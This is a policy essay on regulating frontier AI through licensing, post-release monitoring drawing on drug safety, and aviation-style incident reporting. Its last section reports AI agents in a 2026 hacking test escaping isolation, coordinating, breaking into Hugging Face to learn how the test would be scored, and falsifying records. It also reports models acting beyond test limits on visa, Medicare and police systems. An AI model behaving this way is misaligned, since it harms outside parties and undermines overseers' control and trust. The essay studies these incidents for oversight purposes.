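*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early and detailed case for considering licences. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. One of them, Jade Leung, helped build the British testing programme, so at least one of its builders was familiar with licensing.

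The paper compares licences with weaker ways of enforcing safety standards. Companies could certify themselves voluntarily, or a supervisory authority could fine and publicly name those that broke the rules. But such an authority mostly acts after a breach, while a licence can prevent a dangerous release. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI work, and only if other rules seemed inadequate. They warned that it might be too burdensome for the models of 2023.

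The paper also suggests that a release licence might not be enough. Before a model's release, thieves can steal it, and developers often use it internally or let crowdworkers test it. A company may also build a powerful model that it never intends to release. The paper cites other fields where the US government controls dangerous work before anything goes on sale. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate for test flights, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

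Anderljung and colleagues also proposed what should follow from a risk assessment:

- If severe harm is extremely unlikely, even after later improvements to the model, the developer can release it without extra restrictions.
- If testers find no severe risk but are still unsure, the developer limits who can get the model's weights and watches closely for new dangers, perhaps for 12 months.
- If only some uses are dangerous, the developer adds measures such as identity checks, limits on further training and bans on certain applications.
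- If safeguards cannot reliably contain a severe risk, the developer does not release the model and considers deleting it.

An assistant that can help design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them falls into the group with some dangerous uses. UK AISI could make the same assessment today, but it could only recommend the restrictions.

*Certified Safe* turns the idea into a process modelled on aircraft certification. It would apply to any model whose planned training exceeds a large threshold of computing power:

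1. Before training, the developer gives the regulator details of the model, a timetable and estimates of how its abilities will grow. The regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures, then authorises training.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, it lists the requirements that the finished model must meet. The developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
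3. After training, the developer runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a "deployment card" with the conditions for legal release, along with instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

The paper also suggests estimating a model's abilities at intervals during training. If the estimates are well above the developer's forecast, the regulator learns early that the model is hard to predict. A test just before release would reveal the same abilities but leave the regulator much less time to respond.

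The computing threshold is a weak point. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that it may put safe models through the whole process unnecessarily. Anderljung and colleagues identify the opposite problem, that better data and algorithms can produce a leading model with less computing. *Certified Safe* also warns that a developer could use a model internally without authorisation, so inspectors would need to see more than the version intended for customers.

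### Why the 2023 proposals failed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a new agency to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. It would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of any company that broke safety standards.

The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework that September. An independent body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents.

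*Certified Safe* lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, among the other prominent supporters of approval. Anderljung and colleagues cite an American poll from January 2022 in which 52% of people supported approval in advance for certain AI systems, and a later one in which 70% did.

Altman's suggestion and Blumenthal and Hawley's outline did not give Congress a bill to vote on. In December 2024 a group of senators introduced one, the U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*. It would have prohibited the deployment of risky models, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

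President Trump then took office and revoked the previous administration's reporting rules. Altman also changed his position, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. The licensing proposals had lost their best-known supporter in the industry, although this probably mattered less than the change of president.

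Congress has also struggled to pass much milder AI laws. A House committee approved 11 AI bills in July 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In September, Trump dismissed calls from AI executives for a slowdown, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports.

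Under another bill, the FRONTIER Act, the government would license independent organisations to audit AI developers, but developers would not need a licence for their models. The commerce secretary could still suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Officials would have to notice the danger and act, whereas under a release licence they could stop a model by withholding approval.

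### The American AI Security Act

On the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Representative Josh Gottheimer objected that its purely voluntary approach "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He and Representative Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Gottheimer argues that private testers are useful but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

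MeriTalk describes the main provisions. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Before releasing a covered model or deploying a substantially modified version, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

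The NSA could extend its 30-day review only once, by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government did not finish the review in time.

For this short list of dangers, the bill would create a system very close to a release licence. The deadline protects companies from indefinite delay, but it also makes public safety depend on how quickly the NSA works. Frances Kelsey restarted the review period for thalidomide by asking for better evidence. If the NSA could not do the same, a developer might benefit from submitting a model that was hard to test or poorly documented. The Commerce Department could reduce this problem by starting the review period only when a submission is complete.

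The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That improves the prospects for a new version, since Gottheimer is a Democrat. But overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so supporters would need either Trump's agreement or many Republican votes.

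### One failed test under each system

Suppose a developer gives the government a new model to examine. On day 12, testers find a jailbreak that makes the model give usable instructions for one stage of making a biological weapon. The model passes every other test.

Under voluntary testing, the testers tell the developer what they found. The developer might then train a new classifier, delay the release, or decide that its account checks are enough and release the model on schedule. Officials could try to persuade it to wait, or look for another legal power, as they did with Fable 5.

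Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA might recommend a classifier that blocks the jailbreak, followed by another test. Under either system, the developer could object that the instructions add nothing to what people can find with a search engine, but under the bill it would generally have to win that argument or fix the model before release.

| Situation | Voluntary testing | American AI Security Act |
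|---|---|---|
| The developer does not want a test | It can refuse | It must give the NSA access before release |
| Testers find the jailbreak | They advise the developer | The NSA can recommend a fix, which the developer must generally make |
| Testers need more time | The developer decides whether to wait | The NSA can get one extension of 30 days |
| The review is unfinished at the deadline | The developer can release the model | The developer can release the model |
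| The developer later makes a substantial change | It decides whether to offer the model again | The NSA reviews the new version |

The bill makes no difference if the review is unfinished at the deadline. Testers could know about the jailbreak on day 12, but if they hadn't finished their other work by day 60, they would apparently lose the power to hold the model back. An interim order covering dangers they had already confirmed would fix this.

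### Objections to licensing

One objection is that there is no agreed standard for how safe a model must be. Anderljung and colleagues admitted in 2023 that existing evaluation methods were not robust or comprehensive enough to support one. A regulator might therefore refuse harmless models, or approve dangerous ones and give the public false confidence.

Supporters of licensing can reply that some licence conditions do not require a general measure of safety. An inspector can check whether a company protects its model from theft, records incidents and assesses risks before training. A regulator can also concentrate on a few severe dangers, as the Gottheimer bill does. And companies already decide whether models are safe enough to release, without an agreed standard. Licensing would give some of these decisions to a public authority, though it would not make them easier.

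Licensing could also favour large companies, which can afford lawyers, security teams and months of paperwork. Altman's early support for it fits the suspicion that established developers want rules their smaller rivals cannot meet. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and proposed subsidies and other help for smaller developers. A high threshold for needing a licence would also exempt most companies. The most capable models already cost more than $100 million to train in 2024, according to *Certified Safe*, so few small firms would have needed a licence. If training becomes cheaper, more of them could need one unless the government updates the threshold.

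A licence requirement would delay every covered developer. A 60-day review would last about as long as the gap between OpenAI's public release of GPT-5.6 and its release of GPT-6 Astra in 2026. People defending computer systems would also have to wait for a better tool. The government could limit the harm from delay by reviewing a model while its developer was still testing it, or by letting trusted defenders use it early. Delays can also happen under voluntary testing. Fable was unavailable for more than two weeks in June 2026, even though no law required approval for its release.

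The Fable case also shows the risk of political misuse. Officials who can refuse a licence could use that power to punish a company they disliked or to demand an unrelated favour. Secret criteria would make such misuse harder to detect, and an intelligence agency such as the NSA would probably keep some of its criteria secret.

The best reply is that officials stopped Fable without a licensing law. Such a law could limit them if it required published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court, but without these protections it could give them a permanent power. The bill's deadline helps, but it doesn't protect a company from an unreasonable recommendation that arrives on time.

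Revoking a licence cannot remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a decision before release matters more for these models than for those a company hosts itself. But an American licensing requirement cannot stop a foreign developer from putting a model online or criminals from downloading it. Gottheimer has also introduced a bill to bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices, but it would not stop private individuals from using them.

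Licensing could still delay access to a dangerous ability if an American model was well ahead of its rivals. Anderljung and colleagues argued that an ability should count as dangerous only if access to the model makes harm significantly more likely than it would be without that access. If people can already download an equally capable foreign model, refusing a licence to an American one would achieve little and deprive defenders of a useful tool. The regulator would therefore need to keep testing foreign models, including those whose developers had never applied for a licence.

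### Setting a pass mark

A licensing authority would have to turn test results into decisions. Suppose it refused a licence to any model that gave dangerous help even once during a test. A model that gives such help in 10% of attempts would still pass a ten-attempt test about 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>), assuming the attempts are independent. With 50 attempts, it would pass only about 0.5% of the time.

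A longer test would catch more dangerous models but also fail safer ones. A model that gives dangerous help in 1% of attempts would fail the 50-attempt test about 40% of the time. Whether it should fail depends on who can use it and how often they can try. An attacker who could make 300 attempts without being caught would succeed at least once about 95% of the time, while one whose account was closed after three attempts would probably get no dangerous help. The authority would therefore need evidence about the developer's other protections and a decision about how much risk the public should accept.

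Licensing therefore depends on testing. *Certified Safe* recommends improving evaluation techniques and starting to define release conditions before any approval system begins. Voluntary testing can help with both. A licence could also guarantee testers access to a model and the right to examine it again after major changes.

Licensing could also make testing harder if companies became less open with the testers, as the EU's AI Office has reportedly found. The Commons committee's plan to keep UK AISI separate from the new regulator might reduce this problem, whereas the American AI Security Act would have the NSA both test models and make binding recommendations.

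## What can be learned only after a model is in use?

Even a licensing authority with months to test a model would see only a tiny share of what people later do with it. Drug regulators face the same limit, because some side effects appear only after millions of people have taken a drug, or after patients have taken it for years. About 4% of new drugs eventually leave the market because of serious harms that trials missed, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026).

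### How medicine finds late side effects

The oldest method is to collect reports of suspected harm, as the FDA does in its databases. Such reports are cheap to collect and can reveal harms that nobody thought to look for. But people fail to report more than 90% of serious drug reactions, according to Moslemzadeh and colleagues, and a doctor may not suspect a drug of causing something as common as a heart attack.

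Active monitoring doesn't depend on anyone's suspicions. Researchers search health records to see whether people taking a drug fall ill more often than others. The FDA created a system for this, called Sentinel, in 2008. By 2016 it held data on 178 million members of health plans, as Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) report in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

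Since 2007 the FDA has also had a general power to make companies run further safety studies after a drug is approved. If the evidence points to a serious risk, the agency can require a new warning on the label or withdraw its approval, though companies often withdraw the drug themselves.

### The case of Vioxx

The FDA approved rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999, after trials with about 5,000 patients (FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers*). In June 2000 the agency received the results of VIGOR, a larger trial that compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis.

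Vioxx caused about half as many serious stomach and gut problems as naproxen, but 0.5% of the patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen (about 20 people against four). The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, the researchers suggested that naproxen was protecting patients.

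Scientists urged the FDA to ask for more safety trials, but it asked only for precautions on the label, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. The new warning appeared in April 2002, which was 22 months after the FDA received the VIGOR results. The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial Merck was running to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. This trial did have a placebo group, and it showed a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes after 18 months of treatment. By the time Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, more than 80 million people had taken it.

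Health records might have revealed the danger much earlier. Patadia and colleagues searched databases covering about 30 million people in four European countries. By the third quarter of 2000, people taking Vioxx appeared to have heart attacks at 4.5 times the rate of people not taking it, though the ratio later settled at about two. In the World Health Organization's database of spontaneous reports, the link did not cross the researchers' warning threshold until the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. About 93% of the 2,422 heart attacks in those reports happened while Vioxx was still on sale, but people reported them only after the danger became public.

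The European result is weaker than it looks, because the method did not correct for other differences between people who took Vioxx and people who didn't. Researchers would also have had to wait six months to a year for the data.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British records to deal with some of these differences. They found that current Vioxx users had an 18% higher risk of a heart attack, stroke or heart failure than similar past users, but the link was clear only with three years of data. They then compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before the illness with that patient's earlier use. This comparison showed an 83% higher risk, and the link was clear after two years. Both methods pointed to harm, but their estimates of its size differed widely.

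Moslemzadeh and colleagues also suggest that Vioxx could have caused 1.3 million additional heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. They get this estimate by applying the APPROVe results to all 80 million users. The estimate is probably too high, because many people took the drug only briefly, and the British records showed a higher risk only after more than three months of continuous use.

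The FDA's advisers then considered two similar painkillers from Pfizer, Celebrex and Bextra. They recommended keeping both on sale with strict warnings and no advertising to consumers, but the FDA later asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra (*Getting It Right*).

### The arithmetic of rare harms

Doctors found it hard to link heart attacks to Vioxx because heart attacks are common anyway. Other harms are hard to find because they are rare. If a drug seriously harms 1 in 10,000 people who take it, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.9999<sup>3,000</sup>) of including even one case. If a million people then took the drug, it would harm about 100 of them.

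A trial would need about 30,000 participants for a 95% chance of seeing one case, and a single case might look like bad luck.

An AI model can reach far more people than most drugs. If a model with 100 million users seriously harmed 1 in 10,000 of them, it would harm 10,000 people. Rarer failures matter too, because each person uses the model many times. If those users each had ten conversations a week, a failure that occurred once in a million conversations would happen about 1,000 times a week. A tester who ran 10,000 realistic conversations would have about a 1% chance of seeing it.

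These probabilities assume that each use is independent. That is often wrong for AI, because everyone who uses a hosted model shares the same system. A faulty update can affect all of them on the same day, and thousands of people can copy a jailbreak that one person posts online. For the same average rate, the expected number of harms does not change, but they might all occur in one week after months without any.

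Tests may also be less independent than they seem. Suppose a failure is possible in only 1% of situations, and in those it occurs in 1% of attempts, which again averages 1 in 10,000. A tester who made 3,000 attempts, each in a different situation, would have a 26% chance of seeing the failure. Trying 30 situations 100 times each would lower the chance to about 17%.

Unlike people running drug trials, AI testers can deliberately look for problems. A red team that suspects a weakness can make hundreds of attempts to exploit it, so these calculations understate what testing can do about dangers that somebody has already thought of. But a 30-day test, however thorough, can't show whether a year of talking to a chatbot makes people lonelier.

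### What governments could collect about AI

Surveillance of AI would gather several kinds of evidence, each with its own weakness.

| What to collect | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Samples or summaries of conversations | What people use the model for, such as medical advice or screening job applicants | People tell chatbots private things |
| Patterns of misuse | Which attacks people attempt and which safeguards fail | Attackers hide and can use several services |
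| Complaints | Problems that nobody thought to test | Few people complain, and publicity affects who does |
| Effects on users over time | Dependence, lost skills or worsening mental health | Researchers need a comparison group and months of data |
| Performance after updates | Whether a change made the product worse | Someone must take the same measurements before and after |

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposed that governments connect this evidence. For example, they could combine data on how many employers use the same model to screen CVs with reports of discrimination. One biased model used across an industry could shut the same people out of many jobs without any single employer noticing.

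CAISI has studied the obstacles to collecting such evidence. In March 2026 it published Rao, Keller and colleagues' *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which drew on 87 papers and three workshops. Stein, by then at UK AISI, reviewed a draft. Rao and colleagues found no trusted standards for monitoring after release. Workshop participants often said it was unclear what to measure, or what to do after finding something unusual.

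According to the report, how people interact with AI came up more in participants' discussions than in the published research, which may be a sign that researchers had neglected the subject. Capability tests can also reveal little about it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) set out what a regulator would need to act on such evidence. Drawing on interviews with 20 experts and a study of how the FDA oversees medical devices, it recommended an AI ombudsman to take complaints, audits when monitoring raised a concern, and a duty on companies to restrict, suspend or retire a harmful model. It also discussed a proposal to make developers disclose how people use their models, as online platforms do in transparency reports.

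The institute wanted both approval before sale and surveillance afterwards. It warned that companies can cheat on a one-off check, as Volkswagen did on emissions tests.

### Europe's monitoring rule

Under Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, a company that provides a "high-risk" AI system must plan how to monitor it, then collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. Where relevant, the company must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems (AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*).

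High-risk systems include some used in hiring, education and lending. A general-purpose chatbot is usually outside this group, even if millions of people ask it about their health or debts. The Act's separate duties for the most powerful models still apply, but Article 72 does not require their developers to monitor everyday use.

The article also leaves the monitoring to the company, and the stated purpose of the monitoring is to check whether the system still complies with the Act. A company could do this properly and still miss a harm that the Act's requirements do not cover. Police forces and other law-enforcement users do not have to hand over sensitive operational data, so the monitoring may provide less information about some of the uses that worry people most.

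The EU has also delayed and weakened the requirement for a monitoring template. The original text, reproduced in *Chapter IX*, required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. Under the version in force since July 2026, the Commission is to issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

### What developers publish and governments can see

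Developers already monitor their products, and some publish part of what they find. Anthropic's Clio tool groups conversations and produces summaries, so that staff can study patterns without reading individual chats. In a 2025 study of ChatGPT cited by Rao and colleagues, Chatterji and colleagues found that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. In November 2025 Anthropic reported catching what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations.

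In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that meant roughly 1.2 million people. No test before release could have produced this estimate, because it depends on who uses the product and what is happening in their lives.

But OpenAI chose what to count, how to count it and whether to publish the result. Governments do not appear to have had independent access to this kind of data by mid-2026. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that have escaped human control, says that independent monitors, including the AI safety institutes, have the mandate to analyse such data but do not have the data. Cloud companies and model developers hold it. Anthropic promised the US government in June 2026 that it would report significant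 patterns of misuse, but Anthropic would itself find those patterns and judge their significance.

Governments have obtained similar data from other industries. Britain's Office for National Statistics receives regular summaries from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it require businesses to answer surveys. Stein and colleagues suggested creating similar arrangements for AI and extending the institutes' voluntary testing agreements to cover post-release data. *Signals in the Noise* favours a voluntary scheme like those in which banks share warning signs of fraud without revealing their customers' details.

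Researchers can learn a little without the companies' help. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) tests a way to measure government AI use by looking for AI-written text in public documents. The method might show where use is growing, but not whether it is hurting anyone.

### Privacy, cause and control

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, so a government with access to conversations could learn a lot about its citizens' private lives. Removing names may not be enough, because times and other details can still identify someone. Summaries protect privacy better but can leave out details an investigator might need. Stein and colleagues suggest asking users to donate their conversations, though those who agree may not be representative of all users.

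Monitoring can also help users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that monitoring can identify users whom a system might harm psychologically, as well as those trying to misuse it. A company that acts on this information has to decide when to interfere in a private conversation.

Establishing cause may be even harder than it was for Vioxx. OpenAI's figure does not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, since people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. ChatGPT may have helped some of them and harmed others. A developer could get better evidence by giving an update to randomly chosen users first and comparing them with everyone else. Outsiders cannot run that experiment without the developer's cooperation.

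*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) says that the evaluators with the most access often have the most at stake, which makes them less independent. It recommends outside audits and controlled access to data. It also warns against starting with whatever data a company happens to have. For instance, a count of blocked requests might help a company notice a new attack, but it would be a poor way to decide which of two models is safer, since the model with more blocks might have more attackers.

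### Harms that nobody can undo

Surveillance finds harms after they have happened. In the earlier example, a model harmed someone in about 1,000 conversations a week. If the developer took four weeks to notice and fix the problem, about 4,000 conversations would be harmful. Society may accept this for small harms that a company can stop and compensate people for, much as it accepts that some side effects will emerge after a drug goes on sale.

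The developer can stop the harm only if it controls the model. If it has published the weights, people can keep using their copies, and the total harm has no limit. Surveillance also becomes harder. Stein and colleagues point out that cloud companies may still see how customers use an open-weight model, but nobody can collect usage data at scale from people who run one on their own machines.

Some harms are too serious to permit even once. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, a government that waited for evidence from real use would get it only after the epidemic had begun. Switching the model off then would not undo the deaths, whether or not the weights were public.

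The strongest argument for testing first is that a test can reveal a dangerous ability while the developer still has the only copy of the model and before anyone has used it to cause harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute drew a similar lesson from the FDA, that the best time to decide on approval is after a risk can be identified but before it can spread.

The argument is much weaker for harms that tests can easily miss, such as loneliness. But it gives developers a reason to offer a model through their own service before publishing its weights, so that they can watch how people use it while they can still withdraw it. This would extend the approach OpenAI took when it released GPT-2 in stages. Even so, a year of reassuring data from the hosted version would not show what people would do with a copy whose safeguards they could remove.

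## What do incident reports and investigations reveal that tests do not?

Usage data can show that a harm is becoming more common, but it rarely shows how a particular serious failure happened. Learning that requires people to report the failure and investigate it. Aviation has had a system for both since the 1970s.

### How aviation learns from mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an unclear approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

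The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the scheme in 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA does not use a report to punish anyone unless it involves an accident or a crime, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

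A third agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975, since investigators may find fault with the regulator. The NTSB can compel companies to hand over evidence. Engineers from the manufacturer and the airline help because they know the aircraft, but the board decides what caused the accident. It can only recommend changes, and the FAA decides whether to order them. People suing for damages after a crash cannot use the board's conclusions as evidence.

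An incident regime built on this model has five parts:

- a definition of the events that count;
- a duty to report them by a deadline;
- protection for people who report near misses;
- an investigator independent of both the company and the regulator;
- an authority that can order a correction.

AI laws have concentrated on the first two.

### Reporting duties in Europe, California and New York

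The table gives the main legal duties as they stood in December 2026.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The authority in the country where the incident happened | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 |
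| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Under the EU AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 requires the company to investigate serious incidents. Until it has told the authorities, the company must not change the system in a way that could hide the cause.

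California's definition is narrower. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, tampers with or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
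- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. An AI agent that stole a company's data without injuring anyone would usually fall outside the definition.

California exempts incident reports from public records requests. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), officials may share the reports with legislators, the governor and the federal government, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymised annual summary. The EU also requires its authorities to protect companies' confidential information.

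This confidentiality protects a company from its rivals and from publicity, whereas NASA's protects pilots from the regulator when they file reports. California's attorney general can see the reports and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law protects employees who raise concerns about serious risks, but it doesn't promise to waive penalties for people who report their own mistakes, as the FAA does.

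### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, using computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give this sequence:

- **Late May.** A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and found that agents were reaching the internet without permission.
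- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **5 July.** Agents had overloaded an internal service, and responders found that the agents had also gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July.
- **11–13 July.** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion itself, published an account. It had told law enforcement but did not know whose AI was responsible.
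- **17 July.** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a *customer*, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19–20 July.** An alert about other suspicious activity led OpenAI to investigate. Staff found stolen Hugging Face login details and connected the two cases.
- **21 July.** OpenAI publicly admitted that its models were responsible.

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to discover that its own agents had done it. The managers who handled the problem on 5 July did not understand why the message board mattered, although another team had seen agents using it in May. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. As with United's warning in 1974, what one group had learned did not reach others who needed it.

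A duty to report near misses might have brought in outsiders two weeks before the attack. But staff would have had to recognise the June alert as a near miss, and they thought the test could safely continue.

### What the investigation added

Government testers had already examined GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. OpenAI wrote that UK AISI's tests had shown such models were increasingly able to carry out long, complex cyber operations. The break-in showed that agents would use this ability against a real company that nobody had told them to attack.

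*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. A test that runs one agent at a time could easily miss agents organising themselves in this way.

The investigation also changed the explanation for the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI would *score* the test. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained that way. In its August account, OpenAI agreed that this belief had led many agents to continue. This matters for preventing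 another attack because hiding the solutions better would not have removed this motive.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved correctly, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. That doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the attack, since agents with easier tasks had less need to ask for help. Testers can still respond by removing broken tasks or training agents to stop and report that they cannot finish.

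Hugging Face discovered a different problem when its staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse records of the attack. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands, so the staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. Red-teamers usually look for safeguards that let too much through, rather than ones that hinder people responding to an attack.

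After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the computers around it during ExploitGym tests. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. This is OpenAI's own result, but it suggests that even a good test of the finished product might have given little warning of what happened inside the company.

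### How independent was the investigation?

Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI chose the period that the outside reviewers could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. It had agreed in advance to let them describe the main terms of their work, and they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. But their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the earlier incidents during training, how the company had handled its own investigation, or whether its planned fixes would work. The public account of the missed warnings therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's word, although the company says CrowdStrike, a security firm it hired, helped validate its key findings.

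The three investigators also admitted that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions. NTSB staff have less reason to worry about this because the agency does not need an invitation to investigate.

The investigators' evidence was also difficult to analyse. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning and actions, many of them extremely long, and had to use AI agents that were often unreliable to read much of this material. Some of the agents under investigation had also learned to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they checked.

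METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists some of METR's questions, including whether training had rewarded the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Answering them fully could take weeks or months and would require much deeper access. No American agency has the NTSB's role for AI, so a developer can still decide how much of this work outsiders do.

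### Other incidents and their delays

The break-in at Hugging Face became public quickly compared with some other incidents in 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models entered three outside organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic announced it on 30 July |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications | May and August | Anthropic reported it to the government and made it public in October |
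| An OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files in Australia | 18 June | The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 12 weeks later |
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to police in Philadelphia | July | Anthropic found it in late September and told the police in early October |

Models from Meta and Google also reached real companies during tests.

In the visa case, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

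Philadelphia's police complained that Anthropic had taken about two months to find and report the false tip. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a 15-day deadline that starts at discovery would not have made the company find it sooner. To speed up discovery, a law would have to require developers to monitor their models during training and testing, or to search their records regularly for unauthorised actions.

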